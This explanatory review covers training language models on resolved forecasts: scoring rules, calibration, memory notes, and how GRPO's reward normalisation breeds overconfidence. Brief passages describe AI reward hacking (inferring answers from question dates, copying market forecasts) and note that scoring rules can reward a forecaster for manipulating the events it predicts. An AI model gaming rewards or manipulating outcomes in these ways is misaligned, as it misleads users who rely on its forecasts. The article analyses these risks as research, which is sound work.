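# Should Deployed Models Learn from Resolved Predictions? Evidence, Methods and Alignment Risks

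## What it means for a model to learn from a resolved prediction

Large language models can forecast events. For example, a model asked whether a spacecraft will reach orbit by June can search the news, reason about what it finds and state a probability. The prediction is resolved when the outcome becomes known. Learning from a resolved prediction means comparing the forecast with the outcome and using the comparison to change how the model forecasts next time.

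The idea has drawn interest partly because models already forecast well. The forecasting developer Mantic reports in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* that in autumn 2025 its system beat the combined community prediction and most of the professionals in the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting tournament. The system ran on off-the-shelf models that, as far as Mantic knows, nobody had trained specifically to forecast. Training them on outcomes was the obvious next step, and by 2026 several groups had done it.

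### From question to feedback

A forecasting question needs a question date, a resolution date and wording that leaves little room for argument. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang et al., 2025) uses an example dated 12 December 2023: will SpaceX launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024? The question date limits what the forecaster may know. The resolution date is the day the outcome becomes known. This question resolved yes on 14 March 2024.

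*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the whole cycle every day. Programs collect candidate events from 72 websites and turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will fall between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle with public evidence. About 2,050 remain each day, and the system keeps 500 across a range of subjects. The forecasting model receives these questions at 20:00. It must search the web at least once before answering, and it makes four complete attempts, or rollouts, at each question. The system stores the searches, their results and the final probabilities.

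The system then waits until 20:30 the next day, when a resolver (the person, program or data source that determines how a question came out) looks up each answer. The system calculates a reward for every stored rollout and uses the rewards to adjust the model.

Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, because a website had not yet updated or an event had been rescheduled or cancelled. Han and colleagues discard those questions, so the model learns nothing from more than a third of its forecasts. The remaining questions presumably over-represent events that finish on schedule and are reported promptly.

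Resolvers also differ. FutureWorld uses a separate lookup program for each type of source. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, which reads later news but never sees the forecasts. Its mistakes add noise to the training, but the forecaster cannot influence its decisions.

Once a question resolves, a model can learn from the outcome by updating its memory or its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Learning through memory leaves the weights unchanged. *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) has the model reanalyse a resolved question using later evidence, compare that analysis with its original reasoning, and revise written notes that it will read before similar questions. For forecasts of app-store rankings, a useful note would be to focus on recent ranking changes and advertising bursts, and to give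 little weight to a famous brand. Such notes are hard to write because an outcome shows that a forecast was off, but not which piece of evidence the model misread.

Weight learning changes the model's parameters. Han et al. and Turtel et al. both use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same question and makes the better ones more likely. Weight learning doesn't require anyone to write down the lesson, so there is no written lesson to read afterwards.

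### How a forecast gets its score

Both weight learning and the evaluation of memory systems require a score for each forecast. The usual choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Lee and colleagues cite results from the summer of 2024 on ForecastBench, a regularly updated test. Superforecasters, the best human forecasters, scored 0.096. The median forecast of the general public scored 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, scored 0.122.

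The score comes from meteorology. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a scoring rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs. This property is now called propriety. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

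Plausible rules can fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate. With squaring, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster says 70%.

To see how, take an event whose true probability is 70% and three forecasters who say 60%, 70% and 90%.

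| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.765 |

The expected Brier score weights the two possible results by their true chances. For the 60% forecast, that gives 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. When the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the second term as the Brier score's penalty for a wrong probability. This term is the forecaster's error, which is 0.01 for the 60% forecast and 0.04 for the 90% one. The first term is 0.21 whatever the forecast, so skill cannot remove it. On average, a 90% forecast scores the same here as a 50% forecast,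 because both are 20 percentage points from the true probability of 70%.

The last column shows the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better here, though some authors flip the sign. The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. The 90% forecast scores well below a 50% forecast, which would score −0.693, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Turtel and colleagues, who train on the log score, therefore confine forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

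A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. An evaluator sorts forecasts into bands, often ten, finds the gap in each band between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, normally giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) plotted such bands for the model DeepSeek R1. Events that R1 put at 60–70% happened only about half the time, and a fifth of all its forecasts fell in that band.

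A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled, however. *Calibeating* (2022) illustrates this with two rain forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right, while the other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. A low ECE alone therefore does not show whether a trained model can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

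### Chance, ignorance and the single outcome

A forecast can involve two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that research could reduce, such as not knowing how many sides a die has. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that no research can remove, such as how a fair die will land. Levy's thesis points out that chance can make feedback reward the wrong forecast. The right forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but each roll resolves as yes or no, and when a six comes up, a forecast of 100% gets the best score.

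The table above shows the same problem. The 90% forecast scores best if the event happens, and the 60% forecast scores best if it does not. The honest forecast of 70% never scores best on a single question, only on average over many questions.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by about 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before chance becomes an implausible explanation. The score gap between the 60% and the 70% forecaster is 0.01, so under the same upper bound on luck, it would take roughly 400 independent questions to separate them. Real questions often are not independent, since a single election result can settle dozens at once.

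Lee and colleagues add that comparable cases are scarce. The United States elects a president once every four years, each time in different circumstances, so there are few similar outcomes to average. They argue that for a one-off event, the price on a prediction market (a site where people bet on what will happen) is probably a better guide to the underlying probability than the outcome is. When there are many similar events, the outcomes are the better guide.

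Levy tried to measure how much the noise harms training by using a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the model was rewarded for getting close to the true answer. For a second version, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with the result of a weighted coin flip, so a problem whose answer was 40 was labeled 100 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise. A third version was rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. After 512 examples, the model trained on true answers got about 75% right, the format-only model got about 67.5%, and the coin-flip model averaged 65%. Training on the noisy labels was, if anything, slightly worse than rewarding format alone.

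This result is only weak evidence against learning from outcomes, because 512 examples is few and Levy has since qualified the finding. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using the standard form of GRPO, which other researchers have linked to overconfidence on chance events, and says the choice weakens the thesis's findings on outcome-based training. The noise slows learning but does not make it impossible. Turtel and colleagues got a clear improvement from outcomes alone, using a model with 32 billion parameters and 5,120 resolved questions.

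### Three settings that are easy to confuse

People use "learning from outcomes" for arrangements that carry quite different risks.

Most of the published work trains a model on past questions before release. Mantic used about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025, all from after its model's knowledge cutoff. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and let its model search only for material published before each question's cutoff. The risk specific to training on past questions is leakage, meaning that information from after the forecast date reaches the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes leakage through the evidence the model reads from leakage through its weights, which happens when the original training data already contained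 the answer.

Past questions also allow reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without getting better at the task, although the model cannot change the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is facing the question in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could not have resolved to yes yet.

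A live research loop such as FutureWorld forecasts open questions and learns when they resolve. The answers cannot leak because they do not exist yet at the time of the forecast. Other shortcuts are still possible. For example, FutureWorld's agents may read prediction markets while they research, and could learn to copy the market's forecasts. Missing answers and resolver errors matter more here because they enter the training every day. The model also drifts, meaning that unintended changes in its behaviour or accuracy build up over successive updates. Forecasts that stay in the laboratory, though, have almost no effect on the events they predict.

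Once a model is deployed and people act on its forecasts, a forecast can change the event it describes, an effect known as performative prediction. Lee and colleagues give the example of a recession forecast that frightens investors and so damages the economy. Deployment also gives outsiders a reason to interfere, for instance by publishing misleading pages for the model to find. Gaming and drift still occur, as they do in the research loop, but now they affect users.

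Offline training can carry the risks of deployment, so the boundary does not depend on when the training takes place. For example, a company might collect the questions its customers asked last year, look up the outcomes and train the model on them. This resembles training on past questions, but if the customers acted on the model's answers, its earlier forecasts helped produce some of the outcomes it now learns from.

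### What supporters and critics disagree about

Supporters like this kind of training because the reward comes from real outcomes. Much of the training that makes chatbots useful relies on human raters, who may prefer an answer because it sounds convincing, or on other models acting as judges, which have their own biases. A temperature reading in Dallas avoids both problems. Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes as independent of the model and call them "free supervision", because the labels become available over time without anyone having to annotate them. Their trained model improved its Brier score by 27% and roughly halved its calibration error.

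Critics object to the assumption that predictions cannot influence what happens. Strictly proper scoring rules reward honesty under that assumption, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that the guarantee fails in general when predictions can affect outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that such rules can even reward forecasters for manipulating the world. For example, an honest forecaster expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 on an event with a 70% chance and 0.09 on one with a 90% chance, so a forecaster able to push events towards certainty would gain by doing so. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces this concern about question-answering AI to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke, and notes that most of the literature on eliciting honest forecasts assumes that predictions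 do not affect outcomes.

The critics rely on mathematical models and toy simulations, while the supporters trained models on events that were already over. Neither approach establishes what happens when a model in daily use learns from forecasts that people relied on. Turtel and colleagues did not test feedback during deployment, and Xu and colleagues still list the feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes as an open problem.

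## Storing lessons in memory instead of weights

The simplest way to let a model learn from a resolved prediction is to write down a lesson and show it to the model before its next forecast. How much this helps depends heavily on what the model is forecasting. Feedback has clearly reduced errors on numerical series, such as electricity use or road traffic, where outcomes arrive constantly. Results are less consistent for one-off news events. One system improved its forecasts over ten weeks of questions, but other memory systems have given mixed results, and a test of nine models found no benefit for any model.

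### How a system turns outcomes into lessons

Building a memory takes five steps: logging the forecast, comparing it with the outcome, extracting a lesson, filtering the lessons, and retrieving the right ones for a new question. ForecastCompass, Chang and colleagues' note-keeping system, performs all five.

The agent begins a forecast by naming up to five factors that could decide the outcome. It then searches the web and assigns probabilities. The system has to save the reasoning with the forecast before the question resolves, because a model that has seen the answer cannot reliably reconstruct how it would have reasoned without it.

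After the question resolves and the agent has reanalysed it with later evidence, a language model compares the new analysis with the original, looking for factors that the forecast missed or misread and for mistakes in turning evidence into a probability. It pools its findings from similar questions, such as those about whether a commodity price will pass some threshold, and keeps the findings that recur. It is told to leave out answers, dates and conclusions about particular people or companies, so that its notes do not become a list of past results.

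When a new question arrives, the system assigns it to a category and gives the agent the notes for that category. The notes on commodity prices include advice to start from an official price published the same day and a warning against treating several related signals as independent evidence. A second model checked the category choices on one set of questions and judged 88–94% of them correct, depending on the week.

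Filtering is the hardest step, because notes can fit last week's questions too closely. Chang and colleagues revised the notes one to four times on the same week of questions from FutureX, a benchmark of upcoming real-world events. Going from two revisions to four improved the Brier score on that week from 0.217 to 0.190. On the following week, the score worsened from 0.221 to 0.308, about the same as with no memory (0.310).

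Testing the notes on held-out questions did not solve the problem. In a later week, Chang and colleagues held out a fifth of the questions. The version of the notes that scored best on them, at 0.142, scored worst the week after, at 0.240. They attribute this to weekly changes in the mix of topics.

### Why one miss is rarely a lesson

Chance makes filtering harder still. Suppose one forecaster is well calibrated. A second is overconfident, and its "70%" events happen only 60% of the time. Telling the two apart takes about 170 forecasts of 70%. That is the number needed for a test with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging the calibrated forecaster and an 80% chance of catching the overconfident one:

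n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 172

The normal distribution gives the values 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The square roots measure how much a single outcome varies for each forecaster, and 0.1 is the gap between 70% and 60%. If only a fifth of a model's forecasts are at 70%, it needs about 850 resolved questions to get about 170 forecasts at that level.

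A single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence. The calibrated forecaster misses 30% of the time and the overconfident one 40%, so if both were equally plausible beforehand, one miss raises the probability of overconfidence from 50% to 57%. A model asked to explain the miss can usually find a reason in later news coverage, but a lesson drawn this way is usually hindsight.

Some lessons need far fewer cases. If an agent read the wrong statistic or misunderstood the resolution rules, one question can be enough to reveal it, because the mistake has nothing to do with luck. It makes sense to store such corrections quickly and to require much more evidence before changing how confident the model is.

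### Do lessons improve forecasts of events?

Chang and colleagues tested ForecastCompass with two models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, on FutureX and on Prophet Arena, another benchmark of real events. They built the first notes from one week of resolved questions and then forecast the following weeks' questions. Searches could return only material from at least a week before each question resolved.

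Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, it is double the usual score, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. The table gives averages for weeks 2 to 4 because Chang and colleagues used week 1 to choose the number of revisions.

| Benchmark and model | Brier, no memory | Brier, notes never updated | Brier, notes updated weekly | ECE, no memory | ECE, notes updated weekly |
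|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena, GPT-5-mini | 0.157 | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.136 | 0.088 |
| Prophet Arena, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.212 | 0.137 | 0.116 | 0.124 | 0.098 |
| FutureX, GPT-5-mini | 0.218 | 0.197 | 0.175 | 0.218 | 0.162 |
| FutureX, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.245 | 0.231 | 0.195 | 0.263 | 0.186 |

Memory improved both accuracy and calibration in all four cases. On Prophet Arena, most of the improvement in the Brier score came from the first week's notes. On FutureX, the weekly updates contributed about half or more of the improvement.

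Chang and colleagues got the most convincing result when they ran GPT-5-mini on six more weeks of FutureX after finalizing the settings. The Brier score fell from 0.227 to 0.196, with an improvement in every week, and ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.161.

Notes from earlier weeks generally helped in later weeks, especially once the notes drew on more resolved questions, although the benefit did not grow steadily. Notes written with Gemini-2.5-Flash also improved GPT-5-mini's forecasts on FutureX, so an operator could change models without rebuilding the memory from scratch.

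It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning from outcomes. The notes on sports matches include the advice to start from betting-market odds, after removing the bookmaker's margin. A designer could have put this good advice in the prompt without seeing any results. Chang and colleagues did not compare their notes with general advice written without knowledge of the outcomes, so their results don't show how much of the gain such advice alone would produce.

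Outcomes alone were not enough. Chang and colleagues also tested Reflexion, a general method in which the model writes a reflection on each result and rereads relevant reflections later. Reflexion used the same forecasting prompt and outcomes, but GPT-5-mini's four-week average on Prophet Arena was 0.150 both with Reflexion and with no memory. ForecastCompass scored 0.075 over the same weeks.

The later analyses that supply the lessons are also unreliable. On the same questions, GPT-5-mini scored 0.109 when it could read evidence from after the outcome, worse than ForecastCompass scored without it. Chang and colleagues suggest that hindsight made the model overconfident.

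### A null result from nine models

Kacholia (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, tested a more direct form of reflection. Nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, forecast 87 training questions from the forecasting site Metaculus in batches of five or ten. After each batch, the model received its forecasts and reasoning, the outcomes, short accounts of what had happened, and its Brier score. It then wrote a critique and rewrote its own forecasting prompt. Kacholia started with a strong prompt from earlier research so that easy fixes to a weak prompt would not be mistaken for learning.

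On 49 separate test questions, the final prompt was not significantly better than the original for any model. GPT-4o-mini became significantly worse. With batches of five, its Brier score (on the usual scale) rose from 0.254 to 0.315. Its probabilities had risen by about nine percentage points, although only 53% of the test events happened. The prompts also grew longer with each revision.

Kacholia's test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its margin of error was about 0.02 or more in every comparison, while ForecastCompass's improvement over the six extra weeks would be about 0.015 on the usual scale if every question were yes-or-no. But there was no sign of a benefit either, since the final prompt did worse than the first in 13 of the 17 comparisons.

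The batch size may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten forecasts of 70% will get at least five wrong about 15% of the time, so a model that rewrites its prompt after every ten questions will often be reacting to bad luck. Kacholia's models also used the same prompt for every subject, whereas ForecastCompass keeps separate notes for each type of question and looks for patterns that recur.

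Research on people has produced similar findings. Kacholia describes a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal in which participants forecast college football games over four weekly sessions. Learning the results of the games did not improve their forecasts. Participants who also saw how closely their probabilities matched actual frequencies became better calibrated, though they sometimes became worse at distinguishing likely winners from unlikely ones.

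### Three months of daily feedback

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) replayed the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 and asked agents 330 questions based on Al Jazeera's reporting, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister. On each simulated day, an agent could read new articles, revise its open forecasts, and see the answers and scores for questions that had just resolved. In one set-up, it also kept notes on individual questions and a separate list of general lessons.

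The agents' accuracy rose over the three months, and the best agent, GPT 5.5, finished with about 25% of its top answers correct. News kept arriving during that time, and a question usually gets easier as its resolution date approaches, so the rise does not show that the agents learned from outcomes. When Goel and colleagues stopped the agents from writing notes, all three models they tested did worse. But the notes contained evidence and earlier reasoning as well as lessons from resolved questions, and no run removed only the outcomes.

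Two other experiments suggest that feedback alone did little. In one, GPT 5.5 received no new articles after the first day, though it presumably still saw the outcomes. Its final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% when it kept receiving them. It also grew more confident without new evidence, until its overall score was worse than if it had made no forecasts.

In the other experiment, every agent started with the poor initial forecasts of the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. The agents could see their negative scores as questions resolved, but none recovered enough to match the score of an agent that made no forecasts, although some had scored well when they started from their own forecasts.

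Goel and colleagues saw agents treat the old explanations and lessons in their own notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. But when a search returned only weak evidence, agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier forecast instead of overreacting.

### Learning before the outcome is known

An agent can sometimes find its mistakes before a question resolves. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Milkyway, a system that forecasts the same open question on several days. Each time, it records its forecast, reasons, sources and uncertainties. A language model then compares the records and can add guidance on what to track, which evidence to use and when to stay uncertain. The guidance cannot include a predicted answer.

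In one question, Milkyway had to forecast a measure of migration into China's Hebei province. It first looked at the wrong statistic and forecast 35.20. After comparing its records, it wrote guidance to stay cautious until it found the right measure, and later added guidance to use a particular view of a migration website. Its next three forecasts were between 5.2 and 5.5, and the true value was 4.48. Versions without this guidance made final forecasts of about 27.

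Returning to a question can help even without memory, because new evidence appears and the agent gets another attempt. To separate these effects, Wei and colleagues compared three versions of the agent with the same cap on tool use. They ran each version daily from four days to one day before the outcome. They also ran the 6 May questions four times in one day, so that no new evidence could arrive. The table shows the first and last scores out of 100 with GPT-5.4, where higher is better.

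| Version | 35 questions resolving 5 May | 28 questions resolving 6 May | Same 28 questions, four runs in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6 → 50.4 | 53.0 → 60.8 | 54.4 → 52.9 |
| Free-form notes | 46.4 → 52.4 | 56.0 → 63.8 | 57.0 → 44.8 |
| Milkyway's guidance | 44.0 → 58.0 | 50.0 → 66.9 | 51.0 → 56.7 |

Extra attempts did not help the agent without memory. The agent with Milkyway's guidance finished the daily runs six to eight points ahead of it, and was also ahead with two other language models on the 6 May questions.

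The scores were very noisy, though. In the single-day test, the agent without memory scored 54.4, 40.1, 32.5 and 52.9 on the same questions and evidence. In the daily runs, the three versions also began several points apart, before any had written a note. These results support the idea of learning before resolution but are too uncertain to show how large the benefit is.

Wei and colleagues also tested general memory systems that had learned from earlier resolved questions. One, ACE, raised its base agent's score from 46.1 to 52.4 on FutureX and from 55.3 to 59.8 on the daily questions from FutureWorld. Another, MemEvolve, raised its base agent's score from 51.6 to 53.8 on FutureX but lowered it from 61.6 to 60.8 on FutureWorld. MiroFlow, an agent with no such memory, beat both systems on both benchmarks, so choosing a better agent mattered more here than adding memory to a weaker one.

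### Stronger results on numerical series

Numerical forecasting provides much richer feedback than yes-or-no forecasting because the outcome shows the size and direction of the error, not only whether something happened. The outcome also lets a system score every forecast it considered, including those it did not use.

*When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes TimeVolve, a system in which several numerical models make forecasts and a language model reads relevant reports and proposes ways to combine or correct the forecasts. All of these models stay frozen, and outcomes update only three decision rules, which set how much to trust each numerical model, which proposal to choose and how far to follow it.

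For the last of these rules, suppose the numerical models' combined forecast is 100 and the chosen proposal is 110. If the actual value is 104, the best choice would have been to move 40% of the way towards the proposal. TimeVolve waits until the whole forecast period has passed, then uses that 40% as a training example for its next decisions.

To measure how much learning from outcomes helped, Hu and colleagues also ran the same system with its decision rules frozen. Across eight subject areas, updating the rules reduced the average squared error by 6.3% and the average absolute error by 7.6%. The reduction in squared error ranged from less than 1% for the subject area labelled "Social Good" to 17.7% for economic data. Because everything else stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of learning from outcomes much better than any of the experiments on news questions.

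Much of the benefit came from scoring the unused alternatives. The full system had 5.0% lower squared error than a version that learned only from the forecasts and proposals it had used. This comparison is fair only if the outcome would have been the same whichever forecast the system issued, which may not be true once people act on the forecasts.

*Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with an agent called FASE. For each case, its language model chooses one of six forecasting tools after seeing the ten most similar past cases from memory and how every tool performed on them. Separately, a small neural network learns from past errors to rank the tools. The language model's weights do not change.

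Wang and colleagues tested FASE on 29 forecasting tasks. They measured error relative to a simple method that repeats the last seasonal pattern, with that method's error set to 1. Without feedback, the agent scored 0.758, worse than always using the best single tool (0.728). Its error fell to 0.683 with memory alone, 0.687 with the ranking network alone, and 0.679 with both. FASE's average advantage over the agent without feedback grew from 3.8% after 25 forecasts to 8.6% after 500, as one would expect if it was learning.

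The test order may have made FASE look better than it would in real use. Wang and colleagues processed each series from start to finish before moving to the next, and did not align them on a common timeline. Some lessons may therefore have come from dates after the forecasts they informed.

### When memory is worth using

Memory is easier to inspect and undo than a change to the weights. An operator who reads ForecastCompass's sports notes can see the advice to rely on betting odds and delete it if the odds will not be available. Using memory also adds little output text. ForecastCompass produced about 7% more per forecast than the same agent without memory, although this figure does not include writing and revising the notes.

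But a readable note can still be wrong, and a false lesson can affect every similar question until someone notices it. Even a good note can become outdated or corrupted. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that notes based on many past cases are hard to verify. An operator can reduce the risk by recording which resolved questions support each lesson and regularly comparing forecasts made with the current notes, an older version and no notes.

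The model's existing abilities also limit how much memory can help. FASE can choose better among its six tools, but it cannot produce a forecast that none of them can make. Kacholia could not use batches much larger than ten questions because they often exceeded the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can read at once. In FutureSim, Qwen3.6 Plus barely improved with the same notes and daily feedback that helped stronger models partly recover. If a model cannot use the right advice when given it, adding more notes is unlikely to help, and further improvement has to come from a better model or from training.

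## Choosing a reward that keeps forecasts calibrated

Training moves a model towards whatever earns the most reward, so the reward must be highest when the model reports honest probabilities. A strictly proper score such as the Brier score meets this condition in theory, but a standard step in GRPO, the most common training algorithm in this field, can undo it and teach the model to answer 0% or 100%.

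### From a score to an update

Once a question resolves, the trainer scores every rollout. The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score, so higher is better. A forecast of 80% gets −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not. The trainer then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how well the rollout did compared with the others. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

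GRPO needs only the rewards of the group to calculate the advantage. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, give the formula for a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from that average:

σ = √[((r₁ − μ)² + … + (r_G − μ)²) / G]

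The trainer applies Aᵢ to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout. If ρ is the new model's probability of writing a token divided by the old model's probability, training maximizes the average over all tokens of

min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The clip range ε, often 0.2, limits how far one batch of questions can move the model. D measures the model's distance from a reference version, and β sets the penalty for that distance. Only Aᵢ depends on how the question resolved, so any damage to the proper score happens in Aᵢ.

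### How dividing by σ rewards false certainty

Take an event with a true probability of 90% and two rollouts, one saying 90% and the other 100%.

| | Event happens (90% chance) | Event does not happen (10% chance) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| Reward for saying 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Group average, μ | −0.005 | −0.905 | |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.005 | 0.095 | |
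| Advantage of 100%, without division | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of 100%, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

Without division by σ, the expected advantage of saying 100% is 0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.095 = −0.005, so training correctly discourages it. Hits are nine times as common as misses, but each miss lowers the advantage 19 times as much as a hit raises it. Dividing by σ makes hits and misses count equally, so the expected advantage becomes 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8, and training pushes the model towards false certainty.

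*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The forecast nearer to the outcome gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however close together they were. If the true probability is p, the higher forecast has an expected advantage of 2p − 1. This is positive for any p above 50%, so training pushes forecasts towards 100% even for an event with a 51% chance.

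Larger groups have the same problem. For example, four rollouts might forecast 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for an event with a 70% chance. Without the division, the 70% forecast has the highest expected advantage (0.015) and the 90% forecast has the lowest (−0.025). With the division, the 90% forecast has the highest (0.38), and the expected advantage of the 70% forecast is slightly negative.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out which forecast the divided reward favours when the group is very large. For a yes-or-no question, the division multiplies the true odds, p / (1 − p), by σ₀ / σ₁, where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the group's rewards if the event does not happen and if it does. If the true probability is 70% and forecasts cluster closely around it, the Brier score makes that ratio about 70/30, which moves the target from 70% to 84%. Once the forecasts cluster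 around 84%, the target moves to 93%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. On questions with more than two possible answers, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between answers.

The division became standard because it keeps updates at a similar size from one question to the next. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that it has little effect when rewards contain no noise, as when a checker marks a maths answer right or wrong. The division does harm when rewards are noisy and close together. Forecast rewards are always noisy, and they are close together whenever the rollouts roughly agree.

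### Training with and without the division

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested how GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards affects calibration. They used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own known probability of a yes. A tiny model picked one of 99 probabilities for each category and was rewarded with the log score. Standard GRPO drove the forecast to 1% in every category with a true probability below 50% and to 99% in every category above 50%. Without the division, the model learned the true probabilities.

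They also tried two other algorithms, neither of which divides by σ. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, which gives the same advantages as GRPO without the division, apart from a constant factor.

In a second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of real biology experiments. Each question was whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in the cell.

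| Algorithm | ECE, simulated | ECE, biology | AUROC, simulated | AUROC, biology | Accuracy, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, hardly differed between the algorithms, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

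Changing the clip limit in the simulated test made almost no difference, which leaves the division as the cause. But the biology figure for standard GRPO may overstate the damage in normal use. The model's score on validation questions began to fall early in training, and Bereket and Leskovec deliberately continued to see where it would end up, whereas a trainer watching that score would have stopped sooner.

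Ye and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger model that searches the news before forecasting. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, with and without the division and kept everything else the same. Like Chang and colleagues, they used the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. With the Brier score as the reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With the log score as the reward, its Brier scores were 0.779 and 0.687. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training.

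Part of the gap under the Brier reward came from unusable answers, each scored as 2. Of 3,188 answers, 121 were unusable with the division and 3 without it. Under the log reward the counts were 10 and 13, but the gap was just as large, so most of it must have come from the probabilities. Again, the division made no significant difference to how often the model's top answer was right.

GRPO without the division is therefore a reasonable default. It avoids the overconfidence and does not need PPO's second model, so it uses about 60% of PPO's memory, according to Levy.

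### A small model trained on 100,000 questions

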